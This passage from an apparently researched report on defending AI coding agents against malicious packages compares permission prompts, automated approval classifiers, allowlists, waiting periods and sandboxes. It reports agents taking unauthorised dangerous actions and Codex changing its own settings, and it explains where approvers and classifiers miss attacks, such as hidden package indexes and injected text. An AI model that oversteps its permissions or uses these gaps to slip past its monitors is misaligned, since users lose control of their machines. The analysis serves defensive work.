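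Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how such an approver works. File reads and edits inside the project go ahead without review. For most other actions, a second model, called the classifier, first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, leaning toward blocking. If it would block the action, it reviews the same material again, this time reasoning before it decides. The agent receives the reason for a block and can try something else. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code prompts the user.

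With the second look, the system blocks fewer harmless actions but misses more dangerous ones. On 10,000 real actions by Claude Code at Anthropic, the quick answer alone would have blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones, and the full process blocked 0.4%. Anthropic also tested 52 real cases in which Claude had tried to take a dangerous action without the user's authorisation. The quick answer missed 6.6% of these, and the full process missed 17%, or about nine. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission.

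### What each agent asks about

The table shows what happens in each agent's default or recommended mode before an install, a change to the agent's settings, or a visit to a new website. It draws on Anthropic's *Permission modes*, OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* and Cursor's documentation. The Codex entries date from June 2026 and the others from November.

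| Agent and mode | Install | Change to settings | New website |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, auto mode | Classifier decides, and normally allows packages listed in the project's files | Classifier decides | Classifier decides, and normally allows requests that only read |
| Codex, Auto preset | Asks, because commands have no network access | Existing settings folder in the project is read-only; edits outside the project need approval | Searches return stored pages; the browser tool asks |
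| Copilot in VS Code, Manual | Asks, unless a saved rule or the sandbox covers the command | Asks before terminal writes that it detects outside the project | Asks, and can remember the site |
| Cursor, Auto-review | Runs in the sandbox if possible | Sandbox protects Cursor's sensitive settings files | Classifier decides, unless the user has already allowed the request |

Cursor's sandbox can reach PyPI and npm by default, so an ordinary install may run with no prompt and no review. A command that needs a server not on the sandbox's list fails, and the classifier reviews the agent's request to run it outside the sandbox. This check covers unfamiliar servers, which agents often accepted in Bagmar and Saraf's experiment, but not malicious packages in the public registries, where most of the attackers described so far have put theirs.

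Whether Copilot asks for confirmation also depends on its sandbox. Microsoft warns that the harness can approve a sandboxed command before checking the user's approval rules. Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code* adds that the sandbox allows outgoing network connections by default. A developer who turns on the sandbox for safety could therefore see fewer prompts about installs.

These are descriptions of intended behaviour. In the Downloads-folder tests, Codex usually changed its own settings anyway.

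A person answering one prompt can also approve later commands in advance. When Claude Code asks to run `npm test`, for example, it offers to stop asking about any command that begins with those words, and Anthropic says this choice applies to future sessions in the same repository. Copilot in VS Code can save a similar rule. A saved rule for an install command would cover any package name the agent later adds to it.

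Permission for a website can be too broad in the same way. Copilot's command-line agent saves a permanent approval under the site's domain, according to GitHub's *Allowing tools*. A genuine project on GitHub and an attacker's copy of it share a domain, so permanently approving one would also approve the other.

Some approval prompts include an option to turn off most later prompts. In *Run mode not respected*, a thread on Cursor's forum, a user complained that the approval prompt had a pre-ticked box that switched Cursor to Auto-review in all projects. Cursor agreed in its reply that this did not make the user's consent clear enough, but added that Auto-review still sends risky commands to the classifier, so the change did not remove every check.

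### What a person can add

The main argument for asking is that the developer knows things the agent has to guess. An agent may mistake an attacker's package server for one of the company's own, as Claude Haiku 4.5 often did, but a developer at the company might know that it has no such server. The developer also knows whether a package is the one they wanted, which no registry can check.

A prompt also comes at the right time, before any of the package's code runs, whereas agents' own warnings often came after the installation.

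Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work, but only 3% of requests to take a single action. Plans may get more attention because they describe the work in terms the user cares about and appear once rather than dozens of times. However, users may reject plans because they prefer another design, so the 39% does not show that they would notice an attack.

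### How often people approve, and how often they should not

The 3% rejection rate means that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic's earlier post on auto mode gave 93%. Such high rates suggest that many people approve without reading, but the rates alone cannot establish this, because most commands are harmless and a careful reader would approve them too. Habit cannot explain the approval rate of about 99% that OpenAI reports for Auto-review, its automated approver for Codex.

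Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence. The testers did programming work in an environment set up for the study. Once in each session, the researchers replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about their approvals.

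They rejected the dangerous command in 143 cases (13.6%). They rejected about 17% when the prompt came early in a session and about 5% when it came after at least 50 other prompts. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), and its block rate did not change with session length.

Auto mode blocked 137 of the 143 commands that the testers rejected, and another 800 that they approved. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, six more than auto mode alone, which is a gain of less than one percentage point.

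Developers at work may do better than these figures suggest. The testers had no project or passwords of their own to protect, and they may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could hurt them. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it published the study to justify making auto mode the default. But the decline within sessions is harder to explain by the artificial setting, because the setting was the same for early and late prompts. The decline also fits the idea that people stop reading.

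The dangerous commands were also obvious ones. Anthropic does not mention testing a misspelled package or an unfamiliar index, which most people would probably find harder to recognise than a command that deletes their files. The 89% figure for auto mode has the same limitation.

Many users have switched off at least some of the prompts anyway. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line program had written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules covered any Python or Node.js program, which in effect allows almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts turned off. Without an automated approver, these users would often have no check at all.

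### How well the automated approvers resist attack

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test indirect prompt injection, with ten trials of each of 72 scenarios. In auto mode, no attack succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. However, with all permission checks switched off, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09%, so there was almost nothing left for the approver to stop.

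The result for Codex is more informative about approvers. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 19.03% of trials with full access and no review, and in 5.83% with Auto-review, so the approver stopped about two thirds of the attacks that would have worked. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published these figures, so the figures may no longer apply.

The successful attacks in this test would have led to actions such as sending out private data or committing fraud. Anthropic does not report a test with poisoned setup instructions, where the harmful action is an install that the user asked for. An approver that compares an action with the user's request has less reason to object to such an install.

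### What the prompt leaves out

A permission prompt can help only if it shows what is wrong. Claude Code's prompt for a shell command contains a short description and the command itself. If the command is `pip install -r requirements.txt`, the person does not see which packages and versions the file specifies, or whether it adds an attacker's package index. To find out, they have to open the file, which takes much longer than approving the command.

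The command also looks normal in dependency confusion and in the PromptMink campaign, where the package manager selects the malicious package after the person approves the command. When attackers took over LiteLLM, even a complete list of packages would have contained only familiar names. A confirmation prompt shows a misspelled name or a strange server address in the command, but agents already caught most of the misspellings in Bagmar and Saraf's tests.

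Automated approvers can miss the same information. Willison (2026) pointed out on the day of the LiteLLM attack that auto mode's default rules allowed installation from `requirements.txt`, so they would not stop a malicious new release of a package if the file did not pin its version. Anthropic still lists packages declared in a project's files among the things the classifier allows by default.

Its classifier also does not receive the contents of files the agent has read, because Anthropic removes them so that hostile text cannot influence the decision. If an attacker has put an extra index in `requirements.txt`, the classifier receives the same ordinary install command that a person would see. It does receive the project's CLAUDE.md file, but an attacker can write that too.

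Cursor instead lets its classifier open files on the developer's machine, for example to read a script before the agent runs it. The classifier could therefore find an index hidden in a requirements file. But an attacker's text could then also reach the classifier and might cause it to treat the index as legitimate.

Edits to the dependency file are another gap. In Claude Code's auto mode, the classifier reviews changes to certain protected files before they are made. These include `.npmrc`, which can set the registry npm uses, and `.mcp.json`, which lists tools for the agent. `requirements.txt` is not protected, so the agent can add a package to it without review. Anthropic does not specify whether the classifier would then treat that package as one the project had already declared. The classifier's record of the agent's actions includes the edit, so it could still block the install.

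### Reviewing the finished change

Many developers prefer to let the agent work and then review everything it changed. Microsoft advises them to inspect the resulting files and tests, including any changes made by terminal commands, before adding them to the project. For some attacks, this review reveals more than a confirmation prompt does. Comparing the old and new `requirements.txt` shows an added package or index, whereas the prompt showed only the file's name.

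However, the added package may be one line among hundreds. Even a reviewer who noticed it and opened the package might find nothing wrong, as with PromptMink's outer packages. Reviewers also have more to read when agents work without interruption. Anthropic reports that teams using auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests. This may be partly because busier teams were more likely to adopt it, but someone has to review the extra pull requests either way.

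The larger problem is that the review may come too late. Anthropic lets Claude edit project files without a check partly on the grounds that developers can review the edits later through version control. That is reasonable for source code, which does nothing until somebody runs it. But an agent that adds a dependency usually installs it straight away to test its work, so the package's code may have run on the developer's machine before the review begins. Removing the dependency then keeps it from reaching colleagues and customers but does not recover a stolen password. Nor would the review show changes the package made outside the project, such as a new entry in the agent's settings in the user's home directory.

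Singla and colleagues (2026) found that agents chose dependency versions with known vulnerabilities in 2.46% of cases and people in 1.64%. This suggests that reviewers should check the versions agents choose. The percentages do not measure how often either group installs malware, because a new malicious package usually has no entry in a vulnerability database.

### One dangerous prompt among 101

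A harness could ask for confirmation only before the actions that matter most for these attacks: installing a package that is new to the project, using a new package source, and changing the agent's settings. Anthropic's figures allow a rough estimate of how much this would help.

Suppose a developer gets 100 routine prompts and one dangerous one in a session, and the dangerous one is equally likely to come at any point. If the developer rejects 17% of dangerous commands during the first 50 prompts and 5% after that, the chance of stopping the attack is about 11%. Now suppose the harness prompts only for new packages, new sources and changed settings, and five of the routine actions fall into these groups. The developer then sees only six prompts, all within the first 50, so the chance of stopping the attack is 17%.

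That is an improvement, but the attack still succeeds in 83% of sessions. The selective policy also has to recognise that the dangerous action needs confirmation. If it recognises fewer than about 64% of attacks, it does worse than asking every time, because 64% of 17% is about 11%, the share of attacks that asking every time stops. A malicious update to a package the project already uses would not trigger a confirmation request, because the package, source and settings are unchanged.

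The greater benefit may be that a person has time to read six prompts. At 30 seconds each, six prompts take three minutes to read, and 101 take about 50 minutes. If the extra time and a clearer prompt raised the chance of noticing an attack to 50%, and the policy asked about 90% of attacks, it would stop 45% of them. The 50% and 90% figures are invented. Anthropic's study did not vary the number of prompts independently of session length, or test a more informative prompt.

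The rates in the example also come from commands that were obviously dangerous. If the prompt does not display the attack, a person has almost no chance of noticing it under either policy.

### What a useful prompt would display

Before an install, the prompt should show what the package manager is about to download, not just the command. An npm package may bring in about 80 others, too many to read through, so the harness could show only what has changed since the last install: the new package names, the server each would come from, and the file that specified that server. If a new name closely resembles that of a popular package, the prompt could show the two together. It could also show each new version's publication date and whether any code will run during installation.

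The prompt should also show where the agent found the package. A developer may accept a name they typed themselves but want to look more closely at one from a search result, a skill or the README of an unfamiliar project. The harness should take the source from its record of what the agent read, because an agent misled by a poisoned page may repeat the attacker's description of the package.

A prompt to approve a change to the agent's settings could show the old and new values and whether the change affects one folder or the whole computer. If the new setting starts a program or sends the agent's requests to a different server, the prompt should name that program or server. A prompt to approve a request to a website could show the full domain, whether the agent has used it before and what information the request would send. On sites such as GitHub, it would also need to show which account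 owns the page.

Claude Code already follows part of this principle. It offers to remember an approval only if the prompt can show everything the saved rule would allow. For an install, the harness would also have to show every package the command brings in, and ask again if the package manager selects one that wasn't shown.

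## Allowlists, waiting periods and checks before installation

If a harness can list every package an install would bring in, it can also check the list against fixed rules before downloading anything. People tend to stop reading these lists after many installs in a session, but a harness can apply the rules the same way each time. Package managers and company networks can also enforce such rules, regardless of which agent runs the command.

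*Package Security Defenses for AI Agents* (Nesbitt, 2026) recommends more than a dozen of these controls. Andrew Nesbitt, who writes about package managers, argues that models cannot reliably tell safe packages from malicious ones, so the controls should also limit the damage when a malicious one gets through. He adds that agents tolerate delays and obstacles better than people do. That is probably true of a slow check, but less so of a blocked package, because the person using the agent still needs the software.

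### Approved packages and registries

A package allowlist contains the only packages an agent may install. It is the strongest defense against lookalike and invented names, because the attacker's package is not on the list, however long ago the attacker registered it. The list has to cover indirect dependencies too. Otherwise, approving one of PromptMink's clean outer packages would let in the malicious package it depends on.

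An allowlist of package names does not stop an attacker who takes over an approved package, since any company that used LiteLLM would have had it on the list. Approving individual versions would have kept LiteLLM's malicious releases out, but somebody would then have to approve every update.

Nesbitt also suggests rejecting packages below a certain popularity or age. But popularity is weak evidence that a package is trustworthy, because Lanyado's empty `huggingface-cli` package and the token-stealing `codexui-android` both had tens of thousands of downloads.

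A registry allowlist limits where packages come from. Most agents in Bagmar and Saraf's experiment missed attacks in which project files pointed pip to an attacker's server, and an allowlist would have blocked these. It doesn't stop malicious packages on PyPI or npm, or a dependency confusion attack like Birsan's, which used the public registries.

Bagmar and Saraf propose a ranking of sources instead of a simple list:

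| Package source | What the harness should do |
|---|---|
| PyPI | Install, and warn about known vulnerabilities |
| TestPyPI, a separate registry for trial uploads | Warn |
| A private registry that the user has configured | Install without a warning |
| An unknown server that a command or file adds | Block until a person confirms |
| Any server without an encrypted connection | Block |

They knew of no agent or package manager with such a ranking built in. An attacker may be able to defeat such a ranking by changing the configuration. The most successful skill in Qu and colleagues' experiment added an extra index to pip's settings, so the attacker's server could then count as a configured private registry. The harness would therefore need its own list of private registries, stored where the agent cannot edit it.

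A company can enforce its choice of sources with a private mirror, a server that holds copies of public packages and supplies them to the company's machines. JFrog's *Coding Agents Just Reopened Your Software Supply Chain Blind Spot* describes a preview feature that connects Claude Code and Cursor to the company's mirror software. The feature gives the agent the mirror's address at the start of each session, and a separate setup command configures the local package manager.

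A model can ignore an instruction to use the company's mirror, and an install command that specifies another index can override the package manager's settings. To make the mirror the only source, the company also has to block direct connections to other registries. A mirror that automatically copies every new release also passes on malicious ones, unless the company adds a check such as a waiting period.

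### Lock files and agents that rewrite them

A lock file with hashes keeps a project on the exact package files it used before, but only until the lock file changes, and agents often have reason to change it. Nesbitt's *Package Security Problems for AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that regenerates the lock file while trying to fix a broken build. If the project does not specify exact versions, the package manager picks new releases, which may include a malicious one.

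Nesbitt recommends that agents install exactly what the lock file lists and never regenerate it unless somebody asks. If a task needs a new package, the agent should submit the change to the lock file for review instead of installing the package and continuing. The reviewer then sees the change before any of the package's code runs, rather than after the work is finished.

A lock file does not protect users if the first download was malicious. In September 2026, an attacker took over `@dforge-core/dforge-mcp`, an npm package that contains an MCP server. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (2026), the security company CloudSEK advised users to treat any lock file that listed the malicious version as a warning sign in itself.

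### A pin that the agents did not check

Coding agents also install plugins, which add tools, skills and other functions. Kapner (2026), in *Securing Claude Code plug-ins*, writes that the Claude Code marketplace has no central vetting, code signing or sandbox for running plugins. Users therefore depend heavily on pinning, which uses a Git commit hash to tie a plugin to one reviewed version of its code.

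In September 2026, the security company AIR described a way around these pins and named it Plugin4Shell. Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026) reports that Claude Code, Codex, Copilot and Gemini CLI all requested the pinned commit without checking that they had received it.

An attacker who controls a plugin's repository can exploit this in the first three agents by creating a branch named after the reviewed commit's hash. ilSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI* explains that Git may fetch this branch instead of the commit if it is the default branch. The agent then runs the attacker's code while the pin still shows the reviewed hash. Gemini CLI fetched commits differently but lacked the same final check. A package manager that verifies hashes from a lock file avoids the problem because it calculates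 the hash of what it downloaded.

The attack requires no action from the user. Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default, so when the marketplace moves a pin to a newer version, machines that already have the plugin fetch it again and can receive the attacker's code.

AIR overstates the risk when it claims that anyone who installs marketplace plugins in a major coding agent is exposed. The attacker must control the plugin's repository, and for three of the agents, the repository's host must also allow a hash as a branch name. GitHub forbids such names, but Bitbucket and self-hosted Git servers allow them. When asked about Copilot, GitHub pointed to this rule, but the researchers replied that Copilot also accepts repositories hosted elsewhere.

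AIR had told the vendors about the flaw in June. Anthropic fixed it in Claude Code 2.1.179 and OpenAI fixed it in Codex 0.146.0. Copilot had no fix when AIR published its findings, and Google did not plan to fix Gemini CLI, which it had deprecated.

### Disabled install scripts

npm's `--ignore-scripts` option stops packages from running code during installation. pip's `--only-binary :all:` has a similar effect, because it makes pip accept only prebuilt wheels. Both options were off by default in April 2026, according to Nesbitt, while Bun, another JavaScript package manager, already skipped dependencies' install scripts by default.

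Disabling install scripts would have kept the malware in some of the largest attacks of 2026 from running during installation. On 1 June, an attacker published malicious versions of 32 packages under Red Hat's npm scope within 72 seconds. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hijack Red Hat npm Scope to Steal Cloud Secrets* reports that each contained an install script that stole passwords and keys. In August, an attacker took over `keyv`, a library with about 127 million weekly downloads. According to SC Media's *Inside the fourth wave of the Shai-Hulud npm worm*, the malware spread to more than 1,280 packages within hours, and every infected package used an install script.

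Disabling scripts would not have been enough against the AsyncAPI malware, which ran on import, as @IT's *npmサプライチェーン攻撃は新段階に ClaudeやCursorを狙う自己増殖マルウェアの正体* (2026) points out. The malicious version of `dforge-mcp` ran when somebody started the server.

Disabling install scripts may give a person some time between installing a package and running it. A coding agent often imports a new package immediately to test it, so the delay may last only seconds.

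### Waiting periods

With a waiting period, the package manager ignores versions published less than a set time ago. Security companies and other users then have time to find a malicious release before it reaches the project. Nesbitt suggests 24 to 72 hours for agents. Willison lists the package managers that had recently added or improved such a setting:

| Package manager | Version and date | Setting |
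|---|---|---|
| Yarn | 4.10.0, September 2025 | `npmMinimalAgeGate`, in minutes |
| Bun | 1.3, October 2025 | `minimumReleaseAge` |
| Deno | 2.6, December 2025 | `--minimum-dependency-age`, for its update and outdated commands |
| uv | 0.9.17, December 2025 | `--exclude-newer`, which gained support for relative periods |
| pip | 26.0, January 2026 | `--uploaded-prior-to`, with relative periods from version 26.1 in April |
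| npm | 11.10.0, February 2026 | `min-release-age` |

These releases introduced the waiting period as an option, so it protected only users who turned it on. In pip 26.0, those users also had to keep moving a fixed date forward, and Seth Larson suggested using a scheduled job to do this.

Past attacks give an idea of how long the period should be.

| Attack | How long users could receive the malicious version | Would one day have been enough? |
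|---|---|---|
| `dforge-mcp`, September 2026 | About 36 minutes as the newest version | Yes |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Under 3 hours | Yes |
| Nx, August 2025 | Just over 4 hours | Yes |
| Cline, February 2026 | About 8 hours | Yes |
| `torchtriton`, December 2022 | About 5 days | No, but a week would |
| `codexui-android`, 2026 | At least a month | No |
| PromptMink, 2025–2026 | Seven months, across many packages | No |

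Malware may still be discovered if everybody waits to install a new release, because automated scanners can examine a package without waiting for a victim to report it. In the Cline case, StepSecurity flagged the release within minutes.

Scanners do not find everything, however. According to @IT, the AsyncAPI malware stopped when it detected a virtual machine, so a scanner that ran it in a virtual machine might have seen nothing suspicious. The four attacks that a one-day waiting period would have outlasted all involved new releases of existing packages, where a sudden change may attract attention. An attacker with a new package can publish it and wait a few days before promoting it to agents.

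The waiting period also depends on an accurate publication date. A package manager gets this date from the registry, so an attacker who runs a registry could give a new package an old date. A waiting period therefore works best with a registry allowlist.

### Provenance attestations

An installer that requires a provenance attestation (a signed record of the package's build) from the expected repository will reject a malicious version that an attacker built on his own computer and uploaded with a stolen npm token. The requirement would also have made the malicious code in `codexui-android` harder to hide, because that code was in the npm package but not in the public repository.

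In several attacks in 2026, however, the malicious packages had valid attestations because the attackers used the projects' own release systems. In the Red Hat case, an attacker with a maintainer's account added a false release workflow to temporary branches. Boost Security's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* (2026) notes that protection on the main branch did not help because the attacker never touched that branch. The malicious AsyncAPI and `keyv` releases also had valid attestations.

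The attacker who targeted `dforge-mcp` could already change its main branch. Infosecurity Magazine reports that he altered three lines so that any change to the branch would start the release workflow, then rewrote the workflow 14 minutes later so it could publish without supervision. CloudSEK concluded that an attestation shows where a package was built, but not whether its source code was trustworthy.

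An attacker may not even need a maintainer's account. SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026), published by a project that sets standards for build security, describes how an attacker compromised TanStack, a group of JavaScript libraries, in three steps:

1. The attacker proposed a change from a copy of the repository. An automated workflow ran the proposed code with the original repository's permissions.
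2. This code altered a shared cache that the real release workflow later loaded.
3. When the release workflow ran, code from the cache copied its identity token from memory and used it to publish directly to npm.

### Repository names that somebody else could claim

The token in the TanStack attack came from trusted publishing, which npm introduced in July 2025 so that maintainers would not have to store long-lived publishing tokens. A maintainer tells npm which GitHub repository and workflow may publish a package. When the workflow runs, GitHub issues a signed identity token, and npm exchanges it for a publishing permission that lasts only minutes.

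In October 2026, Bloom Security disclosed a flaw in this arrangement, which it called SlugFest. Help Net Security's *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (2026) explains that npm identified the repository only by the owner's name and the repository's name. The identity token also contained the permanent numbers that GitHub gives each owner and repository, but npm did not check them.

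If a maintainer renamed, moved or deleted the repository, its old name could become available. An attacker could then create a repository with that name, add a workflow with the right filename and publish new versions of the package with valid attestations. Comparing repository names might not reveal the change, because the attacker's repository has the name the maintainer registered with npm.

Bloom carried out the whole attack on its own package and found more than 1,500 others exposed to it. Together they had over a million downloads a month, or several hundred each on average, so most were probably little used. GitHub already blocks the reuse of some popular repository names, and Bloom says it counted only available names. Bloom does not know whether anyone exploited the flaw.

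Bloom reported the flaw on 6 June, and GitHub announced a change on 2 October. A new configuration now expires after 48 hours unless the maintainer publishes with it, and the first successful release ties it to the repository's permanent identity. GitHub's statement does not make clear whether this also applies to configurations that maintainers had used before the change.

In *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers*, Adebayo (2026) reports that Bloom blocked a customer's agent from installing one of the exposed packages. This suggests that agents choose such packages, but not that this one was malicious.

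### Sandboxes with restricted networks

A sandbox limits what malicious code can do if the other controls fail. Nesbitt recommends giving an agent network access only while it downloads packages, then running every later step without a connection or access to passwords, SSH keys or environment variables, so that malicious code has little to steal and no way to send it out.

Codex's sandbox blocks the network by default, while those of Cursor and Copilot are more open.

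Allowing only necessary network addresses is more effective than blocking known malicious ones. The AsyncAPI malware could communicate through BitTorrent's network, the Ethereum blockchain and several other channels if its main server was unavailable. An allowlist would block any of these channels that it didn't include. It must also restrict DNS queries, since the `torchtriton` malware used them to send out files and the 0DIN demonstration used them to fetch its commands.

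An attacker can also send stolen data to a site on the allowlist. The malware in both the Nx and `keyv` attacks uploaded secrets to public GitHub repositories, and many coding agents need GitHub for their work. Nesbitt's advice to give agents short-lived credentials that cover only the current task would help, because a token that can only read one project cannot create a public repository.

The protection also ends when a developer runs the program outside the sandbox or installs it on a server. A malicious dependency then gets whatever access the program has there.

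### Approved web domains

A research agent can also have an allowlist of the sites it may read. This would block new websites that an attacker creates for search poisoning, but many useful sites, including GitHub and the kind of forum that the WARP experiment imitated, publish material from strangers.

The harness could allow particular GitHub accounts or projects instead of the whole domain. This works less well for a forum, where anyone may be able to post in a discussion that the agent has good reason to read.

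Official documentation can point to malware, as Clerk's llms.txt file did, so an agent restricted to reading official documentation would still need a separate check before installing anything recommended there.

### A check before each pip command

Bagmar and Saraf combined several of these rules in a program of about 400 lines, which Claude Code runs before each shell command. If the command is a pip install, the program makes seven checks and blocks the command if any of them finds a problem. It looks for:

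1. a name that closely resembles that of a popular package
2. a package that does not exist on PyPI
3. a package first published less than 30 days ago
4. an untrusted package source, or an option that disables certificate checks
5. package sources and vulnerable versions hidden in a requirements file
6. a command that points pip to another configuration file
7. a version with a known vulnerability that a newer release fixes

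The program caught ten of the eleven attacks the researchers tested. It missed the install command in an error message because the package was real and available on PyPI, but every agent had refused that attack without the program's help. The program did catch the vulnerable versions, which no agent had refused to install, so a rule and a model can catch different attacks.

The researchers acknowledge that they tested the program on the scenarios they had built it for. Because the program is open source, a real attacker could study its rules and look for an attack that they do not cover.

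One gap is that the program examines only the text of the command. It lets `uv sync` through because that command names no package and installs whatever the project's files list. Bagmar and Saraf suggest that a finished product should instead check all the packages the package manager has selected, which would also cover indirect dependencies such as PromptMink's malicious inner packages.

Their outline of the program has other weaknesses, though the released code may differ. It accepts any server whose address contains the text `pypi.org`, so an attacker could pass the check with a longer address that includes that text. It treats TestPyPI as trusted, although their ranking calls for a warning. Its age check uses the date of a package's first release, so it would not stop a new malicious version of an established package such as LiteLLM.

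To estimate false alarms, the researchers ran the name and source checks on the 1,000 most downloaded packages on PyPI. The program flagged five (0.5%), all because their names were one character away from another package's, as with `tomli` and `toml`. The rate could be higher in ordinary use, because less popular packages may resemble popular ones more often and the test did not include the age and vulnerability checks.

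### Which control works against which route

The ratings in the table are rough judgments based on these cases. "Partly" means the control works only under certain conditions, such as when the malicious code is in an install script. A poisoned README or llms.txt file belongs in the column for whatever it makes the agent install.

| Control | Lookalike or invented name | Attacker's package server | Useful package with hidden malware | Takeover of a trusted package | Malicious code in a skill | False search results |
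|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved packages | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| Approved registries or private mirror | No | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Lock file with hashes | No | Partly | No | Partly | No | No |
| No install scripts | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| One-day waiting period | Partly | Partly | No | Often | No | No |
| Required attestation | No | Partly | No | Partly | No | No |
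| Restricted sandbox | Limits harm | Limits harm | Limits harm | Limits harm | Limits harm | No |
| Approved web domains | No | No | No | No | Partly | Partly |
| Bagmar and Saraf's program | Partly | Partly | No | No | No | No |

The last column covers false answers, such as a recommendation for a product that does not exist. If such an answer leads to an install, the package controls also apply.

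### What the controls cost

A package allowlist takes the most time, because somebody has to examine each new package. Bloom estimates that agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical company computer and close to 350 on a developer's, not counting dependencies. If one in ten of the developer's packages were new to the list and each review took ten minutes, the 35 reviews would take almost six hours a month for each developer.

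The reviews may take much less time. Adebayo also gives Bloom's figure of two to three direct installs a day on developer machines, or 60 to 90 a month. On the same assumptions, reviewing them would take 60 to 90 minutes a month. Neither estimate includes indirect dependencies, which could add far more packages to review.

A waiting period takes little work, but it delays security fixes as well as attacks. If attackers are already exploiting a flaw, a one-day wait leaves the project exposed for another day. Yarn and uv allow exceptions for particular packages, but someone has to know that a fix is urgent to make one. An attacker could also try to persuade people or agents to make an exception by describing a malicious release as an urgent fix.

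Disabling install scripts can break packages that need to compile code or download extra files during installation. pip's option also excludes packages available only as source code. The user can allow exceptions one by one, preferably in a file the agent cannot edit.

Requiring attestations blocks every package whose maintainer doesn't provide them, even if the package is trustworthy. A registry allowlist or private mirror takes work to set up and maintain, but interferes little with ordinary installs once it contains the sources a team needs. A lock file also interferes little until the project needs an update.

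An agent in a sandbox without a network connection cannot test a program that depends on a database or an outside service unless somebody adds an exception. An allowlist of web domains can stop a research agent from finding the only good source on a subject, especially when the subject is new software.
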